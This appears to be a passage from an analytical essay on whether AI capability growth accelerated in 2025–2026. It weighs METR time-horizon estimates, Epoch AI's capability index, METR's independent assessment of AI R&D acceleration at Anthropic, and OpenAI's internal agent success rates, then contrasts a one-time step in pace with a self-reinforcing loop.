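Adding new systems alone did not change the long-run doubling time. The old-task estimate, which includes systems released up to November 2025, is 196 days, about the same as the seven months METR had found in March. January's four-month figure is the 131-day estimate for systems released from 2023 onward, measured on the new tasks. Shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 131 raises the pace from 1.9 to 2.8 doublings a year. The later starting date accounts for a little over a third of that rise, and the new tasks account for the rest.

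The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the new set an improvement, but had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The seven-month rate was within the margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 on the old tasks (129 to 211 days), but not on the new ones (107 to 161 days). So in January, the evidence for a faster trend since 2023 depended on the choice of tasks.

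A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, about double the six or so that the old rate would have given. Its interval, which Lee highlighted, ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the result was still consistent with the old rate.

The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had already found for systems from 2024, so it is not evidence of a further speed-up during 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours in November 2025. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the best horizon would have reached about 49 hours a year later, but the best public systems reached 27. The gap is small enough to be measurement error, but it doesn't suggest that doubling times were still shrinking.

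Errors in the human timings probably don't explain the faster trend. The errors tested in ErnestScribbler's robustness check of November 29, 2026 changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while the fall from seven months to 3.6 is almost 50%. If errors in only the longest tasks made the newest horizons too long by half a doubling, the growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months would become a doubling every 4.7 months instead of every 4.2, which is still well below seven.

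### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures, using data from 2023 onward. It found strong evidence of acceleration in its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics tests. It found none in WeirdML, which tests whether systems can write machine-learning code for unusual data.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Dividing systems by type avoids searching for a date when the trend changed, but the results could still have influenced Epoch AI's choice of division. Several other curves that bend upward also fit each measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact growth rate, much as Moss couldn't choose among his four curves.

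The timing doesn't quite match this explanation. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until September of that year. Either the estimated date is some months too early, which is common with trend breaks, or something else had already raised the pace.

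There is less evidence of a second speed-up across the industry. OpenAI keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures, the leading models that OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure, measured since late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two indices may not match exactly.

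Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. These figures are close to METR's estimates, but they don't independently confirm them because the rule comes from METR's data.

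### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outsiders normally see a company's progress only when it releases a model. METR investigated progress inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR received test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 important staff members and worked closely with two researchers who specialize in measuring AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

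METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

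The second range is rightly wider, because a confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not doubts about the index. If points became easier to gain near the top, the index would rise faster even if the pace of research stayed the same. The index also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check, which METR warns could exaggerate the real improvement.

If METR or Anthropic chose October 2025 as the dividing date because scores rose quickly afterwards, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, for the reason Hansen gave about the 1974 oil shock.

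Readers have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

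METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The article also mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR's independence makes the report much stronger evidence than a company's announcement, but outsiders can't yet repeat the analysis.

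### Public and unreleased models

The speed-up is harder to see in the models that Anthropic has released. Anthropic calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on its index. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored near the trend, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score isn't evidence of how fast the best models were improving. That leaves only the Mythos Preview result to support a faster trend, and a single high score could equally come from one unusually good model or from a lasting change of pace.

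Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a jump at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that the jump was the only change. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Alongside Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times the old rate, and adding results from newer models raised it to 1.9.

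Mixing public and unreleased models can also create a false acceleration. Suppose a company makes the same progress every year and always releases a model three months after training ends. If an analyst dates last year's model by its release and this year's by the end of its training, a year's progress will seem to have taken nine months, making the pace look a third faster. This effect is too small to explain a doubling by itself, and dating every model the same way avoids it.

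### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of AI progress. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. People still directed the work, mostly using AI as an assistant.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the easiest alternative explanation, wasn't the cause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed the most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations,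 and public estimates of the compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

Better algorithms don't have to come from AI, though, since a company can also find them by hiring more researchers or running more experiments. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This finding doesn't directly contradict METR, whose firmest statement was about training compute. It also leaves open how much of the gain came from AI, which outsiders can't determine while Anthropic keeps the main evidence secret.

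The estimates from Anthropic's own staff were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. People also judge these effects badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them about 19% slower.

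Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company as a whole might not be 12 times as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job goes only twice as fast. So a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a much smaller or larger one.

The wording of the question may also affect the answer. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive. This is still a hypothetical question about a different company's tools, but people have to think harder to choose a trade than to estimate a multiplier.

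The earlier rate used for comparison may be too low. METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.5. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which may be easier than moving ahead of them. That would help explain why OpenAI's index shows so much less change.

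### Forecasters who had expected less

The result surprised several close observers. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. In the spring, Todd had thought that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. By November he was extrapolating from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027.

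Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had already raised its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, because of AI's performance on software tasks. It still expected the largest gains on programming work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas.

Surprise can also lead forecasters to correct too far. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March 2026, describes a forecast made about two months earlier for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the middle 60% of the range ran from 15 to 40 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, the forecast looked much too low. But METR reported 27 hours in November, close to the original median, although it had changed the tasks in the meantime.

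### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Progress could also have sped up because companies had started using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. In this method, a system attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. If that caused the speedup, progress might slow down again.

Suppose a company starts by spending 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. It can increase this amount fiftyfold just by raising the share to 50%. After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as total compute. Progress would be unusually fast during the shift and then slow down. On a log chart, the line would have a steep section between two gentler ones, and someone who saw only the first bend would think growth was accelerating.

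*METR Time Horizons* found that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, and set out a possible path in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown. But a trend fitted to several years of data responds slowly to a recent change, and growth in horizons from five hours to 27 hours in a year would also be compatible with some slowing.

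The theory fits the industry's faster progress since 2024 better than Anthropic's since October 2025. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within a year. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic could also have had its one-off gain later than its competitors.

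### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam objects that the tests that show such fast progress are unlike real work. He compares them with records of what agents achieve inside AI companies. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times too high for Google's tasks and 33 times too high for OpenAI's.

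He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's estimates for research tasks, and the other two apply METR's formula for how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

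| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's tests but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly grows. Agents became much better at long tasks, but because their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer, the formula implies that they still often fail short ones. Naam's description of slow growth seems right for work that needs reliability, but not for work where succeeding half the time is useful.

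The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend the formula to tasks far shorter than those in the table. Changing March's 13% success rate by one percentage point can put that month's 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes. Impossible tasks also have a large effect at high success rates. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

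At the 50% success level, the gap between tests and real work did not grow. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February was about 14 times as long as the March figure for OpenAI's tasks, and the 27 hours METR found in November was about 12 times as long as the October figure. Part of this gap is due to how METR times its tasks. METR describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who knows it well might need far less time, as little as a tenth according to Naam.

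OpenAI's success rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to give to agents. The rates can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to pick suitable tasks, and they can understate improvement if researchers trust better agents with harder work. OpenAI warns that changes in the choice of tasks may have affected its results. The rates are better evidence of how useful agents have become than of how fast the underlying models are improving.

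### Ideas and judgement

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reported a 35% success rate for launching training runs. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents still had trouble planning experiments and judging research, and sometimes handed in work that looked finished but needed major corrections.

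Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI researchers gave people most of the credit for the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with important suggestions.

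METR tested more open-ended research with a contest to train a small language model faster. The best two of the six systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster on budgets of up to $10,000, according to The Decoder. METR's rough estimate is that people need $2,500 for each percentage point, so they would have achieved about 4% with $10,000. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no speedup. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI systems' ideas were usable in principle, but many were unoriginal.

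Those results date from July, and newer systems have appeared since. In November Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks, and were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Even models with weak judgement can speed up research a lot. If AI does the programming and people choose the experiments, the work can go twice as fast while all the important ideas still come from people. The need for human judgement would limit progress more later, when there was little programming time left to save.

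### A step or a loop

Several measures clearly show that AI systems have improved faster since 2024 on tests of programming and mathematics. The pace at Anthropic has probably doubled on top of that, but the evidence is narrower. It consists of about a year of scores from one company on an index of easily checked tasks, and much of the supporting evidence is withheld. AI probably caused part of that increase. The 80% figure is an informed judgement, not a measurement that others can repeat.

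None of this shows that the pace will keep rising. A lasting step to a higher speed and the start of a self-reinforcing loop can look the same after one increase, but their consequences are very different. Suppose the pace doubles with every four doublings of the time horizon. That is roughly what happened between early 2025 and spring 2026, if METR's figure for Anthropic holds for the best systems generally. Under that assumption, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. If the first takes 3.6 months, the formula for the time left gives about 23 months until growth becomes infinite.

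If the pace rose by a factor of only 1.3 over those four doublings, the answer is 57 months; if it rose by a factor of 3, the answer is 15 months. All these values are within the range METR considered plausible. If the pace rose in a single step, the formula doesn't apply and there is no such date. Even in a loop, a minimum generation time would keep growth finite.

A step and a loop should be easier to tell apart by late 2027. In the loop with the 23-month limit, the next four doublings would take about 11 months, and Anthropic would then be progressing at about four times its old rate. After a single step, it would still be progressing at about twice its old rate. METR could probably distinguish the two if Anthropic kept the same index and again gave METR access to its unreleased models.
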